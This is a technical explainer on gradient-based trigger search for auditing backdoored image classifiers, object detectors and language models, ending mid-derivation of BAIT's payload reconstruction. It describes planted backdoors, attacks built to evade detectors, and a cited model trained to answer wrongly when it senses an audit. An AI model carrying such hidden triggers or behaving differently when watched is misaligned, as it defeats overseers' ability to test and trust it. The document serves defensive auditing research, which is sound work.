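# Searching for hidden triggers and concealed behaviour in AI models with gradients

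## What the search looks for and what it needs

Gradient-based trigger search is a method of auditing machine-learning models for behaviour that ordinary testing misses. It starts from the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. An auditor can use the weights to calculate how the output would shift if one part of the input changed slightly. By repeating the calculation and changing the input a little each time, the auditor may find an input that triggers the behaviour. Researchers first developed the method for image classifiers and later adapted it, with more difficulty, to language models.

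The usual worry is a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone has trained or edited into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The behaviour it sets off is called the payload. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned. The trigger has to be rare in normal use, according to *TrojAI*, a summary of the backdoor research programme run by IARPA, a US intelligence agency. A common trigger would spoil the model's everyday performance and make its users suspicious. Because the trigger is rare, an ordinary set of test questions will almost never contain it.

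The trading firm Jane Street built a harmless backdoor of this kind into a small open language model for a public puzzle. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushard reports that the trigger was the first 15 digits of pi and the payload was the golden ratio written out in English ("one point six one eight..."). On most other subjects, the model answers like any chatbot.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that represents the token in later calculations. The model outputs probabilities for the next token, and the auditor uses these to compute a loss, a number that falls as the model comes closer to the target behaviour. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the payload. For the payload "one point six one eight",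 if each word is a single token and the model gives each in turn a probability of 90 per cent, the loss is about 0.53. If each probability is 0.1 per cent, the loss is about 34.5.

### The problem as an equation

Take a model $f$ with weights $\theta$, a set of sample prompts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a payload $y$. The search looks for the trigger $t$ that makes the average loss smallest when someone adds it to every prompt:

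$$t^{*} = \arg\min_{t}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i \oplus t),\ y\big)$$

Here $x_i \oplus t$ means prompt $x_i$ with $t$ added at some position. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) sets out the same objective for text, as an expected loss over all inputs in a dataset. A more recent defence, *BadLLM-TG* (2026), replaces the single fixed trigger with a generator that produces a trigger for each input. It optimises the generator's parameters and keeps the suspect model's weights fixed.

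Averaging over many prompts matters because a string that brings out the golden ratio after only one prompt may depend on that prompt, which might already have been about famous constants. If the string works after a hundred unrelated prompts, it is more likely to be the cause.

As written, however, the equation has useless solutions. For example, "Write the golden ratio in words" gets a very low loss on any competent model but reveals nothing. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in models that label reviews as positive or negative. The word "magnificent" legitimately pushes a review towards "positive", so a search has to exclude words like it or it will report them as triggers.

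### Why trying everything fails

Testing every possible trigger is feasible when the trigger is a single token. In *ToxScreen*, a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored language models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested about 24,000 candidate tokens on about 150 prompts each, or about 3.6 million runs for one model. They also added the planted trigger to the candidates, and some of their triggers were phrases that no list of single tokens would contain. Their test therefore measures whether the right candidate stands out once it is on the list, which is easier than getting it onto the list.

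Longer triggers put the full list out of reach. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about a billion ordered pairs, and for five tokens the count is

$$32{,}000^5 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{22}.$$

A machine that tested a million of these strings every second, on one prompt each, would need about a billion years. The search can be even larger in real cases. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, examined models with vocabularies of between 49,152 and 151,665 tokens, and the largest vocabulary allows about $8 \times 10^{25}$ five-token strings. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a harmless backdoor in which nine tokens of Latin switch the model from English to French. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3.5 \times 10^{40}$ nine-token strings. The auditor usually does not know the trigger's length either.

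A search can take far fewer trials if part of the trigger has some effect by itself. Li and colleagues planted the phrase "Tell me seriously" in five small models, and the single token "seriously" ranked among the top five candidates in all of them. They could therefore build triggers one token at a time, keeping the 20 best strings at each length. This takes a few million trials, compared with 27 trillion to test every three-token string. They showed this only on models choosing between two answers.

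### Gradients over the input

Gradients offer a more general way of exploiting structure. The loss depends on both the weights and the input. Training holds the examples fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and moves the weights a small step $\eta$ downhill:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}$$

Trigger search swaps the roles. The weights stay fixed, and the gradient shows how the loss would change with the input:

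$$t \leftarrow t - \eta\,\nabla_{t}\mathcal{L}$$

Backpropagation computes both gradients. The search does not change the model, so an auditor can run it any number of times from different starting points.

The second update works as written for images, because pixels are numbers and an auditor can make one slightly redder. Text is harder, because no token is a small step away from "ledger". *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, notes that image networks are differentiable all the way back to the input, while language models that read tokens are not. In a language model the gradient reaches only as far as the embeddings. An auditor can use it to choose promising token swaps, or can move the embeddings freely and then look for words that match them. Even the first, more cautious use saves a lot of computation.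 Wallace and colleagues explain that one gradient gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary at each position, so a five-token trigger gets estimates for all 160,000 possible single swaps at once. These estimates can be wrong, because they are good only for small changes and a token swap is not a small change.

The loss also might not slope towards the trigger. Researchers in the TrojAI programme found that a backdoored model's output often changes slowly around inputs that carry the trigger. This would mean that nearly correct triggers also lower the loss, giving the search a slope to follow. But the researchers also built backdoors that gradient-based detection missed.

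### Three aims, three standards of success

People run this search for different reasons, and a result that satisfies one purpose can be a failure for another.

An auditor trying to reconstruct a planted trigger succeeds only by finding the trigger itself or something recognisably close to it, which is called recovery. Attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which a candidate produces the payload, cannot establish recovery. Reese and colleagues warn that adversarial examples, inputs optimised to make an untampered model fail, look very much like backdoor triggers from the outside. Recovery rates from Hughes and colleagues and from Khilar are not comparable because the two papers define recovery differently. Hughes and colleagues require the search to return the planted trigger. Khilar, whose method reads the weights without running the suspect model, counts a success when the top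 candidate is any one of the trigger's own tokens, so "ledger" counts for the planted phrase "Quartz ledger:".

The pi model shows how loosely defined a trigger can be. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports that the model gave the golden ratio when asked for the first hundred million digits of pi, and sometimes when asked for the digits of other constants. It describes doubts about whether the real trigger had been found, because so many prompts worked, and eventually settles on pi in general. Jane Street later confirmed that the backdoor fired more widely than intended. Khilar suspects that this is common, because training a model to respond to one phrase plausibly makes similar phrases work too, in which case the trigger is not a well-defined string.

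If the aim is only to elicit concealed behaviour, all of those prompts succeeded. A prompt succeeds if the behaviour appears, the auditor can describe it, and the prompt did not simply ask for it. This aim also covers models with no fixed trigger, such as one trained to pursue an objective that it does not disclose. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an auditing game in which a team with the weights and the training data uncovered a hidden objective, but a team limited to ordinary queries did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, its result does not show how much the weights contributed.

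Finding the worst case for a stated failure is different again, and closer to stress testing. It requires a precise claim to test. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) treats a robustness audit as comparing evidence with a specified claim, within a stated scope and by stated criteria. For the pi model, the claim might be that no prompt under 20 tokens that doesn't request a constant brings out the golden ratio. A single counterexample refutes the claim, whether or not anyone planted the weakness. Wallace and colleagues found such weaknesses in models that nobody had tampered with. One model judged whether one sentence followed from another, and adding a single word made it label 99.43 per cent of true entailments as contradictions. A robustness audit would report this weakness, but a search for backdoors would have to discard it as a false alarm.

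### What the auditor needs

The search first needs the model's weights, or at least a way to compute gradients through them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access (send inputs, read outputs), grey-box access (some internals, such as output probabilities or activations) and white-box access (everything, including gradients and the ability to retrain). With black-box access, an auditor can still guess prompts and keep the ones that help, but each comparison requires new queries. A developer can also offer some white-box tools through a controlled interface without handing over the weights.

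Who can run the search depends largely on who owns the model. Developers' own teams have full access, and anyone can download an open-weight model such as Qwen or DeepSeek, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes. For the leading closed models, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) described outsiders' access to internals in January 2026 as "currently highly limited". Charnock and colleagues record that two outside evaluators also had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. By November, Goyal and colleagues could describe a range of arrangements, including a few embedded evaluators with significant access. They also tested whether auditors can make up for limited access with more data and computing power. Data and computing mattered more than access for estimating how unfairly a classifier treats two groups, but access was decisive for catching a developer who falsifies the model's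 responses. These tests did not cover trigger search, and a gradient-based trigger search cannot start without some kind of access.

Sample prompts supply the $x_i$ in the equation. They need not come from the training data, which an auditor rarely has. Li and colleagues used 50 film reviews per class from a different collection than the one used to train their models. If the sample isn't varied, the search tends to find strings that work only in the sampled contexts. Some of the TrojAI image backdoors affected only one class of object. Similarly, if a trigger works only on one kind of prompt, a sample without that kind will never show the payload, whatever the search adds to the prompts.

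A clean reference model, meaning a version that the auditor trusts, is useful when there is one. Hughes and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume there will be, and Li and colleagues object that anyone who has a clean model for the job could simply use that. Their objection is strong when the clean model does the same job, but weaker when the suspect is a customised version of a public model, because the public original is available for comparison but lacks the customisation that the owner wanted. The pi model was a customised version of a public Qwen model. The puzzle solver subtracted the original's weights and amplified the difference about fivefold, and the altered model began to recite the golden ratio before the solver had any idea what the trigger was. Khilar's method also uses such differences. It identified a trigger token in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, though in small models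 and with several clean customised versions for calibration, and an attacker who trained against the method defeated it. Without a reference, the auditor loses these shortcuts and also cannot check whether a candidate trigger has the same effect on an unaltered model.

The search also needs a description of the feared behaviour, the $y$ in the equation. Hughes and colleagues assume that the auditor has one, which is reasonable for many audits. A company checking whether its model can be made to drop its refusals, for example, knows what a dropped refusal looks like. But few auditors would think to test whether a chatbot recites the golden ratio unprompted. Without $y$ there is no loss to minimise, so the auditor must first search for the payload. One TrojAI method, BAIT, does this for payloads that are fixed strings. It tries each token in the vocabulary as a possible start of the string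 and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty. The problem is much smaller for an image classifier, because it can only output labels from a fixed list and the auditor can test each one as the possible payload.

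## Recovering a trigger from an image classifier

Trigger search is simplest on an image classifier, because the search can adjust pixels directly and the payload must be one of a fixed list of labels. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) described the method that later work on images usually extends or uses for comparison.

The method relies on the fact that a backdoor needs only a small change to the image. Suppose a traffic-sign classifier outputs "speed limit 80" for any sign with a white 4-by-4-pixel square in the corner. Changing those 16 pixels is enough to make it give that label to every stop sign and roadworks sign, whereas a clean model would normally do so only if much of each picture were changed. An auditor can therefore measure how much the images must change for the model to give them all a particular label, and suspect any label that requires far less change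 than the others.

### A mask and a pattern

Neural Cleanse describes a trigger with two grids, each as large as the image. The pattern $d$ holds colours. The mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which controls how much of the pattern shows. Stamping the trigger on an image $x$ gives

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,d$$

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0 the original pixel stays, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.2, the pattern has 1.0 and the mask is 0.5, the result is 0.6. A sticker either covers a pixel or doesn't, but a mask limited to 0 and 1 would give the search no gradient to follow. With the values in between, the search can fade part of a trigger in or out and measure the effect.

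For a suspected label $y$, the search then solves

$$\min_{m,\,d}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta((1-m)\,x_i + m\,d),\ y\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

The first term is the usual average loss over clean sample images. The second penalises the size of the mask, $\lVert m \rVert_1$, which is the sum of its values and roughly the number of pixels the trigger covers. Without the penalty, the search could paint an 80 sign over every picture. If $\lambda$ is too large, the mask shrinks until the trigger stops working. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the run to make the mask as small as possible while the trigger still converts more than 99 per cent of the images.

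Each run produces a candidate trigger for one label. Because any label could be the attacker's target, the auditor repeats the run for every label, so the total time grows with the number of labels. Wang and colleagues needed an average of 14.6 seconds per label for a face classifier with 1,283 labels, or 5.2 hours in all. Their largest models could take up to 17 days.

They cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3 by stopping every run early and keeping the 100 labels with the smallest masks. They then finished only those runs, plus another 100 picked at random for comparison. Stopping early can drop the right label. Reese and colleagues show a TrojAI model in which the target label's mask was still larger than many others after several rounds of optimisation. K-Arm, a later method developed in that programme, also considers how fast each mask is shrinking and chooses the next label partly at random, so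 a label that starts slowly can get another turn. It reduced scanning time by 62 to 99 per cent compared with methods that run every label to the end.

### The outlier test

The auditor now has one mask size per label and has to decide whether any of them is suspiciously small. Take a digit classifier whose ten runs return masks of these (invented) sizes:

$$96,\ 102,\ 88,\ 110,\ 94,\ 105,\ 99,\ 91,\ 107,\ 22$$

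The median is 97.5. The distances from the median run from 1.5 to 75.5, and the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 7.0. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the values follow a bell curve, and gives about 10.4. The anomaly index of the last label is its distance from the median in these units:

$$\frac{|22 - 97.5|}{1.4826 \times 7.0} \approx 7.3$$

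The usual cut-off is 2, so the test flags this label. It ignores unusually large masks, because a hard-to-reach label is no sign of a backdoor. The test uses medians because an extreme value barely moves them. With the mean and standard deviation, the 22 would inflate the standard deviation and score only about 2.7.

A cut-off of 2 is fairly loose. If mask sizes followed a bell curve, about 2.3 per cent would lie more than two standard deviations below the middle, and the test would flag at least one label in roughly a fifth of clean ten-label models. The test did better than this for Wang and colleagues, whose six backdoored classifiers, for digits, traffic signs and faces, all had an index above 3, while the clean versions all stayed below 2. But this is a small sample, and in the backdoored face model with 1,283 labels the test flagged 23 harmless labels along with the right one.

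### How close the result is to the planted trigger

All six recovered triggers had an attack success rate above 97.5 per cent. They worked at least as well as the original triggers but did not always resemble them.

| Backdoored model | Size of planted trigger | Size of recovered trigger | Same place in the image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 | Yes |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 | Yes |
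| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 | Yes |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.1 | Yes |
| Faces, 2,622 people, square trigger | 3,481 | 311.2 | No |
| Faces, 2,622 people, watermark trigger | 3,598 | 574.2 | No |

The first four models learned their backdoors from training pictures with a white square in the corner. The search found a compact patch in that corner each time, which is a reasonable recovery. An exact copy is unlikely even in good conditions, because a model may not learn the square's precise shape and colour, and the size penalty removes any pixel that isn't needed to trigger the backdoor.

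For the last two models, the attackers had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons. The search found a much smaller trigger, in another part of the picture, that caused the same behaviour. An auditor could use it to tell correctly whether the model had a backdoor, and for which label, but anyone who used it to repair the model could be misled. In the model with the square trigger, Wang and colleagues disabled 30 per cent of the neurons in one layer, starting with those that responded most to the recovered trigger. The recovered trigger's success rate fell to 10.1 per cent, but the planted trigger still worked 87.3 per cent of the time. Retraining the model to give correct labels despite the recovered trigger worked better, reducing the planted trigger's success rate to 3.7 per cent.

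A single run also finds only one trigger per label, even if there are more. When Wang and colleagues planted nine squares in different positions, all making the classifier predict the same traffic sign, they needed three rounds of searching and retraining to get the attack success rate of every square below 5 per cent.

### When the trigger is not a small shortcut

The outlier test assumes that a planted trigger is much smaller than any change that would have the same effect in a clean model. An attacker can break this assumption by using a bigger trigger. If the suspicious mask in the example above had a size of 80 instead of 22, its index would be 1.7 and the model would pass. In the traffic-sign model, squares larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about 19 per cent of the picture, escaped detection. The limit was higher in a model that distinguishes 1,283 faces, because harmless labels need larger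 masks there. The test could still detect triggers that covered 39 per cent of the image.

Some triggers change the whole image, so no small mask can contain them. One attack blends a faint second image over the picture, and another, called WaNet, warps the picture very slightly. No fixed pattern $d$ can reproduce a warp, because the change to each pixel depends on what the picture shows. *BEAGLE* (2023) shows that an inversion method can work against one attack and fail against another, and uses WaNet as one of its examples. In a later comparison in *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025), Neural Cleanse was tested on classifiers of small photographs. It distinguished backdoored models from clean ones with 76.4 per cent accuracy when the trigger was a patch, 63.7 per cent when it was WaNet, and 52.0 per cent when it was a faint wave pattern across the image.

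Neural Cleanse can miss a backdoor that affects only one kind of input. Suppose the white square makes the classifier label stop signs as 80 signs but has no effect on other signs. Neural Cleanse looks for a trigger that converts every picture, so it enlarges the mask until the other signs change too, and the results no longer reveal the small white square. Wang and colleagues suggest searching each pair of original and target labels separately, which worked for one planted pair in a digit classifier. For the 1,283 faces, however, this would take about 278 days instead of 5.2 hours. They propose a divide-and-conquer search to shorten this but did not test it.

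The test also compares labels with one another, so it weakens when many of them have backdoors. If the four next-smallest masks in the example shrank to between 20 and 28, half the labels would have suspiciously small masks, the median would drop to 63.5, and no index would exceed 1. The test can also fail when fewer than half the labels have backdoors. In the traffic-sign model, it became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 labels had them. The search still recovered the right triggers, so an auditor who looked at the recovered patches as well as the index could have noticed them.

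Even a clean model can fail the test, because a small patch that nobody planted sometimes pushes most pictures towards one label. Reese and colleagues call this weakness a natural trojan. Its mask is small for the same reason that a backdoor's is.

### Changing where the search looks

Several later methods still use inversion but do not assume that the trigger is a patch. In *UNICORN*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) argue that earlier methods fail to generalise because they do not account for the many forms a trigger can take. UNICORN optimises a mask and a pattern together with a transformation of the image, for example from pixels into frequencies. A wave that changes every pixel can be a change to a single frequency, so a trigger that is large in one representation may be small in another. Reese and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 95.6 per cent for the triggers that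 UNICORN produces.

That figure shows that the triggers work, but not that the method can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one. In Mirzaei and colleagues' comparison, UNICORN correctly classified 65.3 per cent of the models trained on small photographs when the backdoor was WaNet, only slightly more than Neural Cleanse did.

Other researchers tried to reduce the need for clean sample images. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020) starts from a picture of random noise and looks for a mask and a change that strongly activate neurons inside the model, on the theory that a backdoor leaves some neurons unusually easy to activate. Sun and Kolter's *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023) needs one clean image. Their method first makes the classifier less sensitive to tiny changes by adding random noise to its input. It suits patches, but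 the supplement to *DISTIL* lists warps and photo filters among the triggers it cannot recover.

DISTIL itself makes a larger change. It runs the search through a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. The auditor picks an original label and a target label. At each of 50 steps, the suspect classifier supplies a gradient,

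$$g = \nabla_{x}\log\frac{f(y_{\text{target}} \mid x)}{f(y_{\text{original}} \mid x)},$$

which pushes the unfinished picture $x$ towards the target label and away from the original one. The method also adds a little random noise at every step, so that a pattern which works only when every pixel is exactly right does not survive. If the classifier assigns the finished picture to the target label with high confidence, the picture becomes a candidate trigger. If not, the generator tries again, up to five times.

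DISTIL uses a generator because it learned from ordinary images and tends to produce coherent shapes, whereas a search over raw pixels often ends in speckle that fools clean models too. DISTIL also uses a different decision rule. It adds the candidate trigger to new pictures that have the original label and measures how far the model's predictions move towards the target. A strong effect counts as evidence of a backdoor, whatever the trigger's size. This test needs clean pictures, although the search does not.

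Mirzaei and colleagues' own tests support the use of a generator. On the hardest TrojAI image round they tried, with up to 130 labels and four triggers per model, DISTIL scored 80.4 per cent. When they removed the generator and optimised pixels directly, the score fell to 57.4 per cent, even with clean data. On BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers, DISTIL averaged 88.5 per cent and scored 92.8 per cent on the wave pattern on which Neural Cleanse failed.

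K-Arm, an older method, beat DISTIL in three of the six TrojAI image rounds, including the earliest, where it scored 91.3 per cent to DISTIL's 83.1. Most triggers in these rounds were patches, which K-Arm is well suited to finding. The scores are hard to compare with results from elsewhere because *DISTIL* reports them as accuracies in the main paper but gives the same numbers in the supplement as areas under a curve, a different measure.

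Searching every pair of labels is slow as well. DISTIL took about four minutes per model in the easiest rounds and 14.4 hours in the hardest. A faster version takes about 12 minutes in the hardest round because it tries only one original label for each target, the one that the classifier represents most differently from the target. In Mirzaei and colleagues' results, the faster version scores 2 to 6 percentage points lower in every round, although they write that it doesn't sacrifice accuracy.

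### Object detection

An object detector puts a labelled box around each object it finds in a picture, so a backdoor in a detector has more possible payloads than one in a classifier. A trigger might change an object's label, make the detector miss the object, make it report an object that isn't there, or move a box away from its object.

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) calculate in *ODSCAN* how large this makes the search. The auditor has to consider every target label, every place where the trigger might go and every box that it might affect. A picture of 300 by 300 pixels contains about two billion possible boxes. With $N$ labels and $B$ boxes there are $N \times B \times B$ combinations, which for 80 labels is about $3 \times 10^{20}$, not counting the choice of pixel colours. In one TrojAI round, the organisers allowed ten minutes per model, but existing methods, including Neural Cleanse,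 took about 50 hours on average.

Cheng and colleagues' method, ODSCAN, avoids most of these combinations. It places the trigger only on or near the object under attack, because a patch far away rarely has a reliable effect. One common detector, SSD, proposes 8,732 boxes for every picture and then filters them down to about eight. The proposed boxes already cover almost any area of interest, so ODSCAN searches those instead of considering two billion. It searches them before the filter, because the filter's yes-or-no decisions would interrupt the gradient.

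ODSCAN chooses which labels to examine by stamping random patches on objects and recording which wrong labels become more likely. It keeps the five most promising pairs of original and target label. For each pair, it starts by pushing all the relevant boxes towards the target label at once, then gradually gives more weight to the boxes that respond more. In one example, the loss fell slowly for 20 rounds while the search treated all the boxes alike, then dropped steeply once it concentrated on the responsive ones.

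Attackers can train a backdoor to respond only to an exact shape, so ODSCAN restricts the mask to a polygon and optimises its corners. Because small patches often fool clean detectors, ODSCAN also flags a model only if the trigger works on at least 60 per cent of images and the detector's confidence in the target label is at least 0.8. In a test on 24 models, the confidence requirement raised accuracy by more than 8 per cent.

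With these changes, a scan took 430.8 seconds. Cheng and colleagues tested ODSCAN on 594 models, 304 clean and 290 backdoored, and report an average accuracy of 0.94, compared with 0.61 for methods adapted from image classification. Their detection rates imply that they compared it directly with older inversion methods on 265 models. ODSCAN caught 123 of the 129 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 8 of the 136 clean ones, while Neural Cleanse caught 45 and wrongly flagged 27. DISTIL, a later method, reached only 63.7 per cent on TrojAI detectors. Mirzaei and colleagues did not compare it with ODSCAN, so their claim that it outperforms other methods on these detectors applies only to weaker ones.

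ODSCAN narrows its search by making assumptions about the attack, and it can miss backdoors that don't fit them. In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, published in August 2026, Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained 288 detectors, three quarters of them with backdoors that affect the whole scene. One trigger might hide every object or fill the picture with objects that don't exist. ODSCAN called every model clean, and more than tripling the number of optimisation steps did not help. These attacks have no particular object near the trigger and often no particular pair of labels, so the steps that narrow the search rule out the real trigger.

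This explanation doesn't fully account for the result. One of the three attacks makes the model give every object the same target label, and Cheng and colleagues found that ODSCAN detected such backdoors with 95 to 100 per cent accuracy in 60 of their own models. Since both tests included this kind of attack, some of the failure probably comes from the choice of triggers, detectors or settings. Wang, Zhao and colleagues point to triggers such as chessboard patterns, which they say ODSCAN cannot represent because it assumes a patch of one colour. Cheng and colleagues did recover a hollow circle and a traffic sign, but in those tests they gave the search the correct target label.

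Wang, Zhao and colleagues' own method, DistScan, runs the detector on clean pictures, counts how often each label appears among the unfiltered boxes, and compares those frequencies with the ones in the training data. A backdoor tends to distort the detector's label frequencies even when no trigger is present. DistScan averaged 97 per cent accuracy on the 288 models, with a threshold chosen to give the best result on those same models. It needs the label counts from the training data but not the detector's weights. An auditor can use it to identify a suspicious detector, but not to find out what sets off the behaviour, because it does not search for a trigger.

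## Setting the target for a language model

A language model has no short list of labels to search one by one. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3.4 \times 10^{31}$ different seven-token replies, and the behaviour the auditor is worried about may not be a particular reply. The auditor therefore has to choose what the search should measure, and even a good search algorithm can fail if that choice is poor.

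### An exact string

The most direct target is the probability that the model outputs a particular string. For a payload of $m$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the loss on one prompt is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p_\theta\big(y_j \mid x \oplus t,\ y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}\big)$$

In teacher forcing, the auditor feeds in the prompt, the candidate trigger and the whole payload together, and the model gives a probability for each payload token based on the correct tokens before it. This takes a single pass through the model, and every payload token contributes to the gradient, so it suits a known payload such as the golden ratio written out in words. In ordinary use, as *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) explains, each token the model generates depends on the tokens it has already generated.

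Because of this difference, a useless candidate can have a low loss. Suppose the payload has 20 tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.1 per cent and each later token 99 per cent, given the tokens before it. The average loss is about 0.35, almost the same as if every token had a probability of 70 per cent. If every token did have a probability of 70 per cent, a model that always picks its most likely token would write out the whole payload. With a first token at 0.1 per cent, it would almost certainly start with a different token and never reach the later tokens of the payload.

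Research on how language models learn describes the same problem. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) explains how one early mistake can cause a cascade of errors in free generation, even though the later tokens looked easy during training. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) therefore measures accuracy on the first step separately in a path-finding task. Trigger search also needs a separate measurement for the first payload token, because a backdoored model often gives the later payload tokens a high probability after the first one even without the trigger. Most of the terms in the average loss can then be low before the search has found anything.

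An auditor can correct for this by subtracting the score without the candidate. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), a method for checking whether a developer trained a model on private documents, uses a score of this kind:

$$s = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x \oplus t) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Tokens that are equally likely with and without the trigger cancel out of the score. But a positive score doesn't mean the model will produce the payload. If a candidate raises the first token's probability from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent, the score rises by 2.3, yet the payload remains very rare. The only way to be sure is to let the model generate freely and read the replies.

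Occasionally an auditor has more than the output text. If someone saved the model's scores for every possible next token when the backdoor fired, the search can try to match all of those scores. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) reports that its search method, SODA, recovered some backdoor triggers from such records in under 1,000 iterations. This could help investigate a known incident, but an auditor who has never seen the backdoor fire has no such record.

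### A behaviour

Many behaviours have no fixed wording. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer science questions wrongly whenever a system log suggested that someone was auditing the model. They searched for the trigger with EPO, a gradient-based search over tokens that also favours fluent text. When they used EPO to make wrong answers more likely, none of the text it produced resembled an audit log.

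They then changed the target. They trained a probe on examples with and without the trigger. A probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), and this one gave them a direction in the activations that corresponded to the trigger. When they used EPO to search for text that moved the activations in that direction, the texts it found were much closer to the intended trigger and produced wrong answers in nearly 100 per cent of cases.

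With a better target, the same search algorithm went from failure to near-complete success. But the probe needed examples of the trigger, which is what an auditor is trying to find. An auditor could more realistically use a direction learned from examples of the behaviour, such as refusing a request.

*Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) showed that EPO can target a single neuron, an output token or any direction in the activations. Such searches can return readable text. In *ADAPT* (2026), three raters judged prompts that searches had found for 60 internal features. Among the prompts found by GCG, which uses gradients to shortlist token swaps and then tests them, those that activated a feature more strongly tended to be easier to interpret (correlation 0.645). But a strong activation doesn't guarantee the behaviour, so the auditor still has to check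 the model's replies.

A judge model, a second language model that reads each reply and scores it, can do this checking. Unlike matching against an exact string, it can recognise the same behaviour in different words. But the judge reads finished text, and choosing each word of that text is a discrete step that interrupts the gradient. Each score also requires a full reply. A judge is therefore more useful for testing a shortlist than for steering a gradient search.

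Broad behavioural targets also have many solutions. If the target is "the model stops refusing", the solutions include ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* warns that a search for backdoors is likely to find jailbreaks instead.

### Divergence from the usual reply

An auditor who cannot describe the payload can look for inputs that change the model's behaviour a lot. Let $b_1, \dots, b_S$ be the first $S$ tokens of the model's reply to a prompt without the candidate, and let $p_j$ be its probabilities at step $j$ when the candidate is present. The divergence is

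$$D = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\log p_j(b_j)$$

and it is large when the candidate makes the usual reply very unlikely. The search tries to increase $D$, or equivalently to reduce $-D$.

This target needs no payload, but it rewards far too many kinds of change. For example, "Answer in French" makes almost any English reply unlikely, so it would score highly. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) used divergence to compare two models and found mostly formatting differences, such as headings in one model where the other used bold text.

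Divergence can also mislead if the auditor compares the wrong prompts. *Watch the Weights* (2025) compared the first word of a model's replies across groups of prompts. The model usually answered harmful requests with "Sorry", but with the trigger present it often began with "Sure", as it did for harmless requests. Harmful requests with the trigger therefore looked more normal than those without it when both were compared with harmless requests. Comparing each harmful request with and without the trigger should have shown a large change. An auditor who uses divergence should include prompts on which the hidden behaviour would differ from the model's usual behaviour.

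### Several prompts, with some held back

The search needs to average any target over several prompts, because it tries so many candidate strings that some will do well by luck. Suppose a useless string has a 5 per cent chance of producing the payload on any one prompt. Its chance of working on three independent prompts is 0.0125 per cent, so about 20 out of 160,000 such strings would pass all three. On new prompts, each of those 20 would again work only about one time in twenty. Using ten search prompts would remove nearly all of these lucky candidates, and testing on held-out prompts would expose any that remained.

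Real prompts are less independent than this, so the number needed varies. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability of one payload token following the token before it, averaged over many prompts. The true average was 0.68, but estimates from groups of 20 prompts ranged from 0.16 to 0.77. They needed about 300 prompts for a stable estimate. More prompts make each step of a search slower, so a common compromise is to search with a few and test the best candidates on many more.

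### Reconstructing an unknown payload

An auditor who doesn't know the payload could try to find it together with the trigger. Shen and colleagues tested this first. They searched for a trigger that made the model's first output token the same on every prompt, fixed that token as the start of the payload, and moved on to the next token. Each new step also had to preserve the tokens already found. In one backdoored Llama 2 model, four search algorithms, including GCG, finished with a loss of about 4.5 after 1,000 updates, while the planted trigger and payload had a loss of 0.1.

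Their alternative, BAIT, searches only for the payload. It exploits the weakness of teacher forcing described above. Training on "one point six one eight" teaches a model to produce that phrase after the trigger, but also to follow "one" with "point", "point" with "six" and so on. If few ordinary training examples begin the same way, the model will probably continue the phrase even without the trigger.

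Bayes' rule shows when this should work. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of training examples that the attacker poisoned, and let $A$ and $B$ be the shares of poisoned and ordinary replies that begin with a certain token. Among all replies with that beginning, the poisoned share is

$$\frac{\varepsilon A}{\varepsilon A + (1-\varepsilon)B}$$

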